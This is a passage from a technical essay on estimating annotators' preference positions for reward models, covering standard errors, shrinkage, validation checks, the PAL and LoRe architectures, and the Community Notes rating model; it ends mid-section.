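Suppose the analyst already knows the slopes and intercepts. In the straight-line logit model, one label gives b²p(1 − p) units of information about a position, where b is the slope and p is the probability of the choice. The standard error after n such labels is

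1 / √(n × b² × p(1 − p)).

If the pairs split evenly at the annotator's position, p is 0.5 and the formula becomes 2/(b√n). On a scale where positions have a standard deviation of 1, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 44 labels with a slope of 1 and about 178 with a slope of 0.5, because halving the slope quadruples the number of labels needed.

A standard error of 0.3 is not very precise, since two annotators measured this well have to be about 0.83 apart before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Annotators at the extremes need more labels to reach the same precision. If all the cutpoints are at 0 and the slope is 1, an annotator at 2 makes the same choice 88% of the time and needs about 106 labels. In the congressional data, Seo and colleagues also found that standard errors rose with distance from the centre and with the share of votes a member had missed.

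The table applies the formula to the datasets from earlier, assuming evenly split pairs.

| Labels per annotator | Standard error, slope 1 | Standard error, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (median in PRISM) | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 67 (median in Community Alignment) | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 178 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

These figures are best cases, because the slopes must be estimated too. Even if the annotators' positions were known, the standard error of a pair's slope would be at least 0.63 with ten annotators and at least 1 with four. Errors in different pairs partly cancel when an annotator has labelled many pairs. But the PRISM row is hypothetical, since PRISM has only one label per pair.

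### Shrinkage

A prior pulls each estimated position towards the average, and pulls harder when there are fewer labels. If positions vary with variance τ² and an annotator's own labels give an estimate with sampling variance V, the combined estimate puts a weight of

τ² / (τ² + V)

on the labels and the rest on the average.

Suppose two annotators each have an estimated position of 1.5 before shrinkage, on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The first has 200 labels on evenly split pairs with slope 1, so V is 0.02 and the shrunken position is 1.47. The second has five such labels, so V is 0.8 and the shrunken position is 0.83. The second annotator looks more moderate only because they labelled fewer pairs. The posterior standard deviation is 0.14 for the first position and 0.67 for the second, so anyone who publishes shrunken positions should also publish their standard deviations.

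Shrinkage also affects group averages. If full-time annotators have 200 labels each, part-timers have five, and both groups have a true average of 1, the averages of their shrunken positions will be about 0.98 and 0.56. A researcher could easily mistake this gap for evidence that part-timers have milder tastes. To compare groups, it is better to estimate the group averages directly in the model than to average the shrunken positions afterwards.

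Shrinkage still improves prediction. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to convert a reward model's output into that person's scores from 0 to 100. On held-out ratings, a single line for everybody had a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced this to 23.7, and shrinking them towards the average line reduced it to 23.3. The shrunken lines predicted better than the unshrunken ones for 77% of participants. These lines describe how people use a rating scale and don't give ideal points, but the shrinkage formula is the same, and it helps in both cases because estimates fitted to a few ratings mostly follow their noise.

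An analyst can also shrink annotators towards the average for people with similar covariates, such as age or country. This helps only as much as the covariates predict positions. A prior with variance 1 carries as much information as four labels on evenly split pairs with slope 1. Covariates that explain 20% of the variance reduce the prior's variance to 0.8, which adds the equivalent of one more label. Raj compared the fitted lines with six characteristics of the participants, including age, education and political orientation. After correction for multiple tests, only one relationship remained, between gender and how high people scored in general, and it explained under 2% of the variance. Political orientation could matter much more for positions on political prompts. But shrinking towards a group average gives an annotator with few labels a position that mostly reflects their group, so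 using such positions as evidence that the groups differ would be circular.

### Checking the fit

The analyst should first check that the estimator can recover known positions by simulating labels from them, leaving empty every cell that is empty in the real data, and refitting the model. Seo and colleagues did this with the House of 2011–12, using a matrix of 395 members and 1,455 bills. Their method, the earlier variational method and the Gibbs sampler all recovered the positions well. With preference data, it is better to draw the true positions from the estimated distribution than to reuse the estimates. Unshrunken estimates are more spread out than the real positions, which makes the test too easy, while shrunken estimates are less spread out, which makes it too hard. A second simulation should give every annotator the same position, to measure how much spread the estimator produces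 when there is none.

Passing this check shows only that the method works if the model is true. The next step is to test whether the positions predict held-out real labels better than two simpler models do. The first is a pooled Bradley-Terry model, and the second adds a reliability slope for each annotator but no positions. If the second predicts as well as the ideal-point model, the annotators may differ only in how carefully they choose.

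The comparison with the reliability model needs log loss as well as accuracy, because positive reliability slopes change how confident a prediction is but never which response it favours. Raj found this with the rating lines, where the pooled and shrunken versions both ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly. The slopes must also stay positive so that they can't stand in for reversed tastes.

Held-out labels must also be independent of the training labels. If an analyst converted four ratings into six pairs, all six should go on the same side of the split. Results for pairs that divided annotators are worth reporting separately, since annotators' positions add little to predictions for the other pairs.

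The analyst should also use held-out labels to choose the number of dimensions. Adding a dimension nearly always improves the fit to the training labels because it adds many parameters. In MultiPref, each dimension adds about 10,000 slopes to a model of 40,000 labels. The analyst can fit models with zero, one, two and three dimensions and choose the smallest whose held-out log loss is within one standard error of the best, estimating the standard error by resampling whole annotators. The final accuracy should be measured on a third set of labels, because the held-out set was already used to choose the model.

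An extra dimension can improve prediction without representing a second taste. When Seo and colleagues (2025) allowed two dimensions, the second could account for some of the protest votes, so the correction changed members' positions less than it had in one dimension. A second dimension among annotators could similarly reflect habits and errors.

Even a gain on held-out labels can come from a coding mistake or from the way the data were split. When pairs have more than one label, the analyst can check for this by randomly reassigning each pair's labels among the annotators who judged it, then refitting the model. This shuffle preserves how divided each pair was and how many labels each annotator gave, but removes any consistency in each person's choices. The gain from positions should then disappear. If it doesn't, something other than individual taste is producing it. The analyst can repeat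 the shuffle 99 times and compare the results with the real gain, which would exceed all 99 shuffled gains by chance only 1% of the time.

Raj ran a related check by permuting the rewards. Some of the improvement in predicted scores remained, because it came from learning that some people score everything high or low. Only a smaller part depended on the real rewards, so most of the total improvement was not evidence that people have different tastes.

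Finally, the analyst splits each annotator's labels in half, estimates positions from each half, flips or rotates one set of positions to match the other, and correlates the two sets. Splitting by prompt is best, because each half then has its own pairs and the two sets of slopes don't share errors. Covariates should stay out of this fit, because they would pull both halves towards the same group average and raise the correlation even if the labels were no more consistent.

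According to the precision formula, the correlation r between halves should be about 0.68 with 67 labels per annotator and a slope of 0.5. The full set is more reliable because it has twice as much data as each half. Its reliability is 2r/(1 + r), or 0.81 here. A correlation far below the expected value suggests that positions vary between prompts or that the slopes used in the formula are too high.

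Comparing each person's earlier and later labels tests for change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that sustained stressful or distressing work may gradually change what annotators prefer, and they propose a plan for testing this. If they are right and people change by different amounts, the correlation between early and late labels should be lower than the correlation between random halves of the labels. A change that everyone shares would not lower it.

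### When the same person rates the same response twice

Split halves show whether people are consistent across different pairs. A narrower test is whether they give the same answer when an item is repeated. PRISM contains some accidental repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues looked at those where the scores differed.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored very similar prompts at least 15 points apart on PRISM's 100-point scale. Of these pairs, 135 had identical prompts, 65 also had identical responses, and 44 also came from the same model. The scores in these 44 pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person probably had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, and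 had formed one on the spot in 14.

This is clear evidence that some ratings are unstable. It can't show how common the problem is, because the 15-point filter had already removed every repeat that agreed. The 44 cases might come from 60 identical repeats or from 6,000. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that base rates can't be estimated from this design. Their broader counts don't show how common the problem is either. At the same similarity threshold, one table has gaps of 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%), and another has them in 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). Both counts are for similar prompts, and people have good reason to give different scores to different responses.

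The same paper does give the total number of comparisons for another dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The dataset includes three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of the 281 comparisons. The rate was 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's controls. Three pairs are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that instability depends a lot on the subject.

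Scores can also change while choices stay the same. A PRISM participant saw up to four responses at once in the opening turn, and might have scored a greeting lower when the alternatives were better. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the responses in the same order. An ideal-point model uses only the choices, so the 44 cases may overstate the problem for it.

To measure how often annotators reverse their choices, researchers should repeat a random sample of pairs and count every repeat, including those that agree. Some reversals are expected. If the model gives an annotator probability p of choosing a response, and the random part of utility is drawn independently each time, the two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% at the cutpoint, where p is 0.5, and 82% when p is 0.9. More agreement than this means the annotator's choices depend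 on something stable that the model leaves out. Less agreement means the model is overconfident about that annotator.

### How common failures show up

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The algorithm found only a local best | Different starting values give different positions and different likelihoods |
| The sampler switches between a scale and its mirror image | Everyone's average position is near zero, and the draws form two clusters with opposite signs |
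| The algorithm stopped too early on a sparse matrix | Positions hardly move from their starting values, and a stricter stopping rule changes them |
| No annotators link two groups | New starting values shift one whole group relative to the other |
| Records are too short | Annotators with few labels cluster near zero with a prior, or run to the limits of the scale without one |
| Careless annotators look like centrists or extremists | Their held-out labels fit worse than predictions of 50% would, or their reliability slopes are near zero |
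| Standard errors are too small | In simulations with the real gaps, 95% intervals contain the true position much less than 95% of the time |
| There are too many dimensions | Training fit improves while held-out log loss gets worse |
| Training and test labels overlap | Positions still improve prediction after the analyst shuffles annotator identities |
| Annotators differ in care but not in taste | The model beats pooled Bradley-Terry but not the model with reliability slopes alone |
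| Positions change during the work | Early and late labels correlate less than random halves do |

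## Predicting response locations from text

Estimators with free item parameters, such as NOMINATE and the Gibbs sampler, locate a response from its own labels. If a response has no labels, the best estimate they can give is the average of the labelled responses. But a reward model has to score the responses that a language model writes during training, and almost none of those will ever be labelled. It therefore needs a function that takes the text of a response and returns its location and valence.

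Such a function also makes sparse data usable. With free parameters, every new prompt adds unknowns, so labels on more prompts don't help to locate the responses to any one of them. A function has a fixed number of unknowns, and labels on one response help to locate others with similar text, even when different people gave the labels. This is the only link between different annotators' labels in PRISM, where no two people judged the same pair. But the function can only pick up differences that show in its representation of the text.

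### From bills to responses

Forecasting votes on new bills poses the same problem. Gerrish and Blei (2011), in *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text*, summarised each bill as a mixture of topics and used the topics to predict the bill's slope and intercept. These predictions, combined with the legislators' positions, give a probability for each vote before it is cast.

Text can also help to place the voters. Kim, Londregan and Ratkovic (2018), in *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text*, modelled US senators' votes and floor speeches together, using one set of positions to explain both. The speeches help to place senators whose votes are missing. Annotators rarely write much, but the short justifications that some studies collect could serve the same purpose.

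Responses are in one way easier to place than bills, because both options in a comparison are texts. A bill's text describes what happens if the yeas win, but the slope of the roll call also depends on the status quo, which the text may not describe. With responses, one function can place each text separately, and the pair's slope and intercept are then differences between the two, as in response-as-item coding.

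An analyst can combine text with free parameters by using the text to set a starting value for each slope and the labels to adjust it. Suppose the text predicts slopes with an error variance of 0.25, and ten labels on a pair give an estimate of its slope with a variance of 0.4. By the same shrinkage formula as for annotators, the labels get a weight of 0.25/0.65, or 38%, and the text gets the rest. For a pair with no labels, the text gets all the weight. Combining the two suits a dataset like Community Alignment, in which a few prompts have ten or more labels and most have one.

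### How PAL places responses and annotators

*PAL* makes predicting locations from text part of the ideal-point model itself. It starts from an embedding, the list of numbers with which a pretrained model represents a text. A map f, usually a two-layer neural network shared by all annotators, turns the embedding into a point in a new space, where distances are meant to match how similar the responses seem to people. The "Tiny" versions leave the embeddings unchanged, while the "Large" versions also retrain the model that produces them.

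The annotators' positions are weighted averages of K prototypes, which are points that training also has to find. Annotator i has K weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1:

aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢₖpₖ.

If one prototype prefers answers of 100 words and another prefers 300, an annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 prefers 150. With three prototypes, the positions fill a triangle.

There are two versions of the model. In PAL-A, the reward of response y to prompt q is minus the squared distance,

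reward = −‖f(y, q) − f(aᵢ)‖².

The published formula has no minus sign, so a lower score in that formula marks the preferred response. *PAL* acknowledges in a footnote to its 2024 preprint that "cost" would be a better name for the score.

PAL-A has no separate valence term, but spare dimensions can serve as one. Suppose there are two prototypes and f is linear, so all the annotators lie on one line, while the space has 512 dimensions. By Pythagoras, placing a response at a distance h from the line lowers its reward by h² for every annotator, just as a lower valence would. A wrong answer can therefore be unpopular with everyone without lying at an extreme point on the dimension where tastes differ.

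In PAL-B, the annotator's position depends on the prompt. Each prototype is now a function gₖ that takes the prompt and returns a direction, and the reward is an inner product:

reward = f(y)·[wᵢ₁g₁(q) + … + wᵢₖgₖ(q)].

The published version again has lower scores for preferred responses, but flipping the sign of every g removes the difference. With two prototypes, PAL-B is the linear factor model in one dimension. If the first prototype's reward is quality plus length and the second's is quality minus length, an annotator with weight w on the first has the reward

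quality + (2w − 1) × length.

The position is 2w − 1, which runs from −1 for someone who wants short answers to 1 for someone who wants long ones.

This form has no reliability slope. An annotator who answers at random can get a position of 0, which removes the effect of length, but no choice of weights removes the effect of quality. The model therefore predicts that careless annotators will reject bad answers as often as anyone else. PAL-B also scales the outputs of f and g to length 1, so rewards lie between −1 and 1 and two responses can differ by at most 2. With a plain logistic curve, no predicted probability could exceed 88%, which is too low for pairs with an obviously wrong answer. Multiplying the reward by a scale factor would remove that limit.

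PAL-B uses the same weights on its prototypes for every prompt. It can therefore represent the earlier programmer, who wants terse answers about code but thorough ones about medicine, only if some mixture of prototypes changes in the same way between the two subjects. A single prototype with that pattern is enough.

A shared map also partly puts different prompts on one scale. In PAL-B, f takes only the response as input, so a given text has the same location whatever the prompt. In PAL-A, f also takes the prompt, so it can shift all the responses to one prompt together and use the spare dimensions to compensate. Comparing locations across prompts is therefore still risky in PAL-A.

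### Training, and placing a new annotator

NOMINATE alternates between people and votes, but PAL adjusts everything at once in small steps. Training begins with random weights and prototypes and repeats the following:

1. Draw a small random batch of comparisons from all annotators.
2. Compute the position of each annotator in the batch from their current weights.
3. Compute the rewards of the two responses in each comparison.
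4. Compute a loss, which is small when the chosen response has the clearly higher reward.
5. Change the map, the prototypes and the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the summary experiments, the annotators' weights had a learning rate 50 times that of the two-layer networks, to help them move between prototypes early on.

To place a new annotator, the analyst freezes the map and the prototypes and fits only the K weights to that person's labels. Because the weights add up to 1, a model with two prototypes has only one number to estimate. Before the person has labelled anything, the analyst uses the average weights of the existing annotators as an initial guess.

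With a logistic loss, fitting the weights in PAL-B is a convex problem because the reward is linear in them, so any local optimum is also global. In PAL-A, the weights pass through the neural network, so the path between prototypes can curve and the search can get stuck in a poor local optimum. *PAL* recommends PAL-B as the default and warns that PAL-A may take extra engineering to train well.

The paper also proves that when f is linear, the number of labels each annotator needs grows with K, whereas in an earlier result without prototypes it grew with D, the length of the embedding. The proof assumes pairs of points drawn at random from a sphere and at least on the order of D² annotators. For an embedding with 768 numbers, D² is about 590,000, and Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators. The result explains why sharing prototypes should save labels, but it gives no usable estimate of how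 many a real project needs.

### Planted tastes and real ones

PAL's best-known results come from a version of the Reddit TL;DR summaries by Li, Lipton and Leqi. It keeps the ten most active workers but replaces their preferences with a rule about length, so that a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter one. PAL-B-Large predicted 92.8% of the held-out synthetic choices with two prototypes and 60.0% with one.

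For the test on new annotators, *PAL* took 31 other workers and randomly assigned 70% to prefer long summaries and the rest to prefer short ones. After ten labels from each, PAL-B-Large was right 91.6% of the time. Li and colleagues' own method, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation (which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model), scored 55.3%. That method treats every new person as the average user, whereas PAL had ten labels from each, so the 36-point gap mostly measures the value of those labels.

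If the 31 workers contributed equally to the test, always choosing the longer summary would be right about 70% of the time, which is a better guide to how hard the task was. A program that counted words could learn a person's group from one label and then predict the rest correctly, except for ties. Because the labels contain no noise, PAL's errors must come from misjudging length from the text or from placing people wrongly. These errors also explain why 100 labels per new person raised PAL-B-Large's accuracy only to 92.0%.

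PAL-A-Large did much worse on new annotators, scoring 90.0% on the original ten but 73.4% on new annotators with ten labels and 74.4% with 100. Both of the lower scores are not far above that of the always-longer rule. Ten times as many labels added only one percentage point, so a shortage of labels can't be the reason. A search that gets stuck would explain the drop, but the map may also have failed to learn what lies between the prototypes because it was trained on only ten annotators.

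The embedding mattered as much as the model. PAL-A-Tiny scored 52.9% on the original ten, barely better than chance, when it used frozen embeddings from the small language model OPT-350M. It scored 73.0% with embeddings from DistilBERT. The annotators were the same, so the difference must come from how easily the map could recover length from each embedding. An analyst who had tried only OPT-350M might have concluded that the annotators had no consistent tastes.

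Pick-a-Filter adds an artificial colour preference to the Pick-a-Pic data. The researchers split 234 users with more than 50 labels each into two equal groups, one assigned a preference for blue tones and the other for red. In half of the altered pairs, they tinted the winning image with the group's favourite colour, and in the other half they tinted the losing image with the colour the group disliked. With the largest share of tinted pairs, PAL-B-Tiny reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumes all users share one taste. A shared model couldn't make full use of the tint, because blue marks a winner in one group and a loser in the other. PAL-B also beat the baseline's roughly 65% on the untinted pairs, so it hadn't learned only about colour.

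The 2024 preprint of *PAL* has a TL;DR table that is easy to confuse with the later results, because it also uses the ten most active workers and has accuracies near 60%. But the preprint describes only a filter on who made the comparisons and where the summaries came from. It doesn't mention relabelling by length, so the labels appear to be the workers' real choices. Extra prototypes made almost no difference on this data.

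| Test | Source of the differences in taste | One shared taste | Several prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, length version (PAL-B-Large) | A rule about summary length | 60.0% | 92.8% (K = 2) |
| Pick-a-Filter (PAL-B-Tiny) | A planted preference for a colour | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| TL;DR, 2024 preprint (PAL-A) | Apparently the workers' own choices | 59.3% | 59.7% (K = 5), 59.5% (K = 10) |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version (PAL-B-Tiny) | The users' own choices | 71.1% | Not reported |

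In the preprint's second comparison, on a larger set of TL;DR workers, accuracy on known annotators was just as flat, staying between 60.7% and 61.0% for every K from 1 to 10. TL;DR workers were selected for agreement with the researchers, which may have left few differences in taste to find. But the text representation was also weak. The preprint used frozen embeddings from a general sentence model and reached 61.4% overall, compared with 65.8% for a reward model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on the same kind of data. A representation that misses much of what makes a summary good could easily miss what people disagree about too. These two explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell from the table which is right.

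The Pick-a-Pic result shows that PAL-B-Tiny is efficient. It came within a point of PickScore with 6.3 million trained parameters, compared with PickScore's 986 million. It used one prototype, so every user had the same position.

In PAL's simulations with three groups of annotators but only two prototypes (K = 2), one prototype landed near a real group and the other landed between the remaining two, matching nobody's tastes. Prototypes therefore shouldn't be described as types of people unless they stay in place when K is increased. According to the preprint, several prototypes can also predict worse than one when there are too few labels per annotator.

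### Rewards as weighted sums

Other researchers reached a similar model without ideal points. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn B basic reward functions from text and give each annotator a weighted average of them:

reward = wᵢ₁R₁(q, y) + … + wᵢB R_B(q, y).

In Bose and colleagues' experiments, each basic reward is a linear function of a frozen embedding. They point out that PAL-B is a special case of their model, in which each basic reward is the inner product of one vector computed from the prompt and another computed from the response. PAL-A is also a special case when f is linear, because an annotator's reward then equals the weighted average of the prototypes' rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. It isn't a special case when f is a neural network, because applying f to the average of two prototypes doesn't give the same result as applying f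 to each and then averaging.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same sum but let the weights be any numbers, including negative ones. They describe LoRe and a method by Shenfeld and colleagues as concurrent proposals of the same architecture, though LoRe's weights, like PAL's, can't be negative and must add up to 1.

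This restriction confines annotators to the region between the prototypes. *PAL* acknowledges that it can't represent a new annotator outside this region. If the two prototypes prefer 100 and 300 words, the model can place a person who wants 500 no higher than 300. During training, PAL-A can move its prototypes outwards until they enclose everybody in the data, so the problem mainly affects newcomers who are more extreme than anyone seen before. It is worst when the first annotators had similar preferences. If they all liked longer answers to some degree, the model places a newcomer who likes short ones at the edge of the region and wrongly predicts a mild preference for longer answers.

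Unrestricted weights solve this, and they also provide a reliability slope, since multiplying all the weights by 0.5 makes every choice less certain. But they are easier to fit badly than weights that must add up to 1, which stay within bounds, because one label from a new annotator can push an unrestricted weight towards infinity. With few labels, the analyst should add a prior that pulls unrestricted weights towards the average annotator, as the Gibbs sampler does with positions.

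Barreto and colleagues tested their model mainly on simulated annotators. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and made each annotator like or dislike each one. The model learned its own features from the labels. Given ten labels from each of 500 new annotators, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices.

One shortcut is to train an ordinary reward model without annotator identities, then refit only its last layer for each person. In the same test, this did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without telling annotators apart don't capture how people differ. That makes sense, because if half the annotators like long answers and half dislike them, length doesn't help predict the pooled labels, and training doesn't reward keeping it as a feature. But refitting a whole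 layer from ten labels would be difficult even if the features were there, so the test doesn't show whether missing features or too few labels caused the result.

They also derive a bound on how far performance on the training labels can differ from performance on the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound doesn't shrink to zero however many labels each one gives. For a fixed number of labels, it is smallest when every label comes from a different person. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a position takes dozens of labels, because that finding is about placing one person and the bound is about learning a map that works for everyone. A project could collect a few labels from each of many people to train the map, then ask for 50 or more from the people whose positions it wants to know.

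### How fair the comparisons were to PAL

Barreto and colleagues didn't test PAL, but Bose and colleagues tested it along with a pooled Bradley-Terry model and variational preference learning (VPL), in which the reward depends on a numerical code that a network computes from a person's labels. All the methods used the same frozen embeddings from an existing reward model. The table gives accuracy on new annotators, averaged over 20 random splits. The standard deviation across splits was between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

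| Data | Labels from each new annotator | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| TL;DR, 100 labels per training annotator | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR, 150 labels per training annotator | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM comparison favours LoRe by design. Each simulated annotator's reward is a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe itself assumes. PAL also did slightly worse than the pooled model on the annotators it had trained on, in all three diversity settings. Since PAL with one prototype is itself a pooled model, this suggests a problem with training or tuning more than with positions.

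The choice of embeddings probably hurt PAL as well. They come from just below the last layer of a reward model that was trained so that a linear function of them would predict preferences. LoRe and the pooled model apply a linear function, whereas PAL has to learn a neural network. In PAL's own experiments with OPT-350M, retraining the underlying model raised PAL-B from 79.5% to 92.8%, but Bose and colleagues kept the underlying model fixed for every method. Their results show that LoRe is better when the embeddings are good and must stay fixed, which is common, but they don't show how the methods compare at their best.

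On TL;DR, with real workers, the gap between PAL and LoRe is about one standard deviation in the smaller setting and two in the larger one. PAL beats the pooled model by 4.9 points when each training annotator has 100 labels but loses to it by 0.5 when each has 150. If PAL's advantage came from real differences in taste, more labels should not have removed it. LoRe's advantage over the pooled model, 6.2 points in the smaller setting and 2.4 in the larger one, is more informative because both models are linear in the same embeddings and differ only in whether annotators have their own weights. So the TL;DR workers seem to differ a little in taste, and the flat results in PAL's preprint are at least partly due to its embeddings.

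The PRISM result is harder to believe. LoRe gains ten points over the pooled model for people who each supplied about four labels. By the precision formula, a position estimated from four labels with a slope of 1 has a standard error of at least 1, which is as large as the spread of the positions. LoRe was also equally accurate on new annotators and those it had trained on (71.0%), while the pooled model, which ignores identity, dropped from 64.0% to 61.0%. That drop suggests the new annotators' comparisons were somewhat harder to predict.

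One possible explanation is that LoRe's weights pick up the topics people ask about instead of their tastes. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and a person who asked about religion in one conversation may well have asked about it again in the next. If one basic reward works best on religious questions and another on recipes, four labels could be enough to show which one to use, even if everybody has the same taste. Prediction would still improve, but that wouldn't be evidence that people disagree.

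Swapping labels between people would test this. The analyst fits each new annotator's weights to the four labels of another annotator who asked about similar subjects, then predicts the new annotator's own choices. If accuracy stays near 71%, the weights carry no information about individual taste. This swap can be used on PRISM, unlike the shuffle described earlier, which needs several labels on each pair.

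### Testing a map before relying on it

The usual way of holding out labels is too lenient for a network that predicts locations from text, because if the same response appears in both training and test comparisons, the network can memorise that it won. The test should hold out whole prompts with all their responses, just as a test of roll-call forecasts must hold out whole bills. To test new annotators as well, the analyst should hold out both people and prompts, fit the new people's weights on one set of unseen prompts, and score the predictions on another.

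The errors can come from either the map or the annotators' positions, and densely labelled prompts can separate the two. On the Community Alignment prompts with ten or more labels, an analyst can hold the positions fixed, estimate each response's slope directly from its labels, and compare it with the slope the map predicts from text. This comparison shows how much of the real variation the map captures. The direct estimates are noisy, so even a perfect map won't match them exactly, and the analyst should simulate how much disagreement to expect. If the direct slopes vary a lot and the predicted ones hardly do, the problem is the embedding, and collecting more labels per annotator won't help.

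A useful baseline replaces the embedding with a few simple features, such as the number of words, the number of bullet points and whether the response refuses, and fits the same annotator model to them. On the length version of TL;DR, this baseline would have beaten every version of PAL. If it also comes close to the neural network on real labels, the analyst should use the simple features, because a position on a scale of word count is much easier to explain.

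## What fits to human judgements of text have recovered

Researchers outside reward modelling have fitted spatial and factor models to people's judgements of short texts, including statements about COVID-19, fact-checking notes and policy proposals. These studies give some idea of the dimensions such models find when the judges are real people. But many of the texts plainly help one political side, and an assistant's answers do so much less often.

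### Which statement is truer?

In *Modeling the Perceived Truthfulness of Public Statements on COVID-19*, Yu and Quinn ask whether people judge such statements by their truth or by party. In the summer of 2020, they had survey respondents compare pairs of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and say which was more truthful. PolitiFact also provided a measure of truth that didn't depend on the respondents. A statement's actual truth explained very little of the variation in how truthful people found it. The speaker's party and the respondent's party explained most of it, because people tended to believe statements from their own side.

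This result comes from the two-dimensional model described earlier, which gives each rater an angle between 0 and π/2. Despite its narrowness, this range can represent members of opposing parties if one score measures how credible a statement is to Democrats and the other how credible it is to Republicans. Suppose a Democrat's statement is at (1, −1) and a Republican's is at (−1, 1). A rater at angle 0 picks the Democrat's statement 98% of the time, and a rater at π/2 picks it 2% of the time. If both parties recognised true statements, truth would raise both scores. The formula has no term for party, so the researchers could compare its estimates with what they knew about speakers and respondents.

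Yu and Quinn also wanted to find groups of raters who perceive statements in the same way. They used a Dirichlet process prior, which lets several raters share exactly the same angle and doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. The prior works as if raters received their angles one at a time. If n raters already have angles, the next one copies the angle of a randomly chosen earlier rater with probability n/(n + α) and otherwise draws a new angle. Large groups therefore tend to grow, and a larger α produces more groups.

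MCMCpack fixes α at 1 by default. Under this prior alone, the expected number of groups is about five for 65 raters and seven or eight for 1,000. An analyst who finds six groups should check whether the number changes with other values of α, or let the program estimate α. Group 2 in one draw may be group 5 in the next, so the useful output is how often two raters end up in the same group.

In the software's simulated example, five of the 65 raters rely almost entirely on one score, five on the other, and the rest on both. Each rater makes 125 comparisons, nearly twice as many as the median annotator in Community Alignment. With fewer comparisons per rater, it would be harder to tell a small group from a few raters whose choices looked similar by chance.

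The survey asked respondents about facts, and they still divided by party, so a reward-model developer who asks annotators to choose the more accurate response can't assume that the remaining disagreement is random. But respondents may have believed a statement because of who said it, or because their party's politicians often make that kind of claim. An assistant's responses don't come from a politician, so only the second explanation could apply, and mostly on political prompts. I expect truth to matter far more on a question like who the South African president is.

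### How Community Notes measures shared approval

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate these notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. It works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the model behind this, which Wojcik and colleagues introduced in 2022. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

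μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ.

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, iᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and iₙ measures how much raters like the note regardless of their viewpoint. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

Subtracting one rater's predicted ratings of two notes, n and m, shows how close this is to the roll-call model:

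(iₙ − iₘ) + fᵤ·(fₙ − fₘ).

The constant and the rater's generosity disappear, leaving the same lead as in the linear factor model. The note's intercept corresponds to c and its factor to λ. X fits ratings by least squares, whereas roll-call models fit choices with a logit or probit curve. X also penalises large intercepts and factors, which pulls them towards zero much as a prior does.

An example shows why the note intercept can measure approval across groups. Suppose 80 raters are at −1 and 20 are at 1, μ is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Every rater at −1 finds note A helpful, and every rater at 1 finds it unhelpful. Note B averages 0.8 within each group. Without the penalties, the model gives the following values.

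| Note | Average on the left | Average on the right | Overall average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

The notes have the same overall average but different intercepts, and X's publication rule uses the intercept. The rule also requires a note's factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so note A would fail both the intercept and factor requirements.

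The intercept measures shared approval only if zero lies between the two sides. Suppose an analyst moves zero to the average rater, which puts the left at −0.4 and the right at 1.6. Note A's factor is still −0.5, but its intercept rises to 0.3, the same as note B's, and every predicted rating stays the same. The intercept is then the overall average again. In X's model, the penalties determine where zero falls. A reward modeller who wants to use the intercept to measure shared approval would have to check where zero falls relative to the main groups of annotators.

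In the real data, the intercept closely tracks X's decisions to publish or reject notes. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a one-dimensional version of the model to 1.57 million notes. In a randomly chosen pair of one published and one rejected note, the published note has the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. The factor alone does no better than chance. This confirms that the refit resembles X's own model, but not that published notes are accurate.

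### Whether one dimension is enough

X represents each viewpoint by a single number "to avoid overfitting", and expects to add dimensions as its data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one dimension is enough. Their main fit used 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. That is less than 0.01% of the possible ratings, but it still averages about 200 per rater and 91 per note. The ratings were unevenly distributed, with the most active 10% of raters supplying 61.5% of them.

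For the main test, they held out 2% of the 55.7 million ratings in a smaller release of the data. The last column is calculated from their errors.

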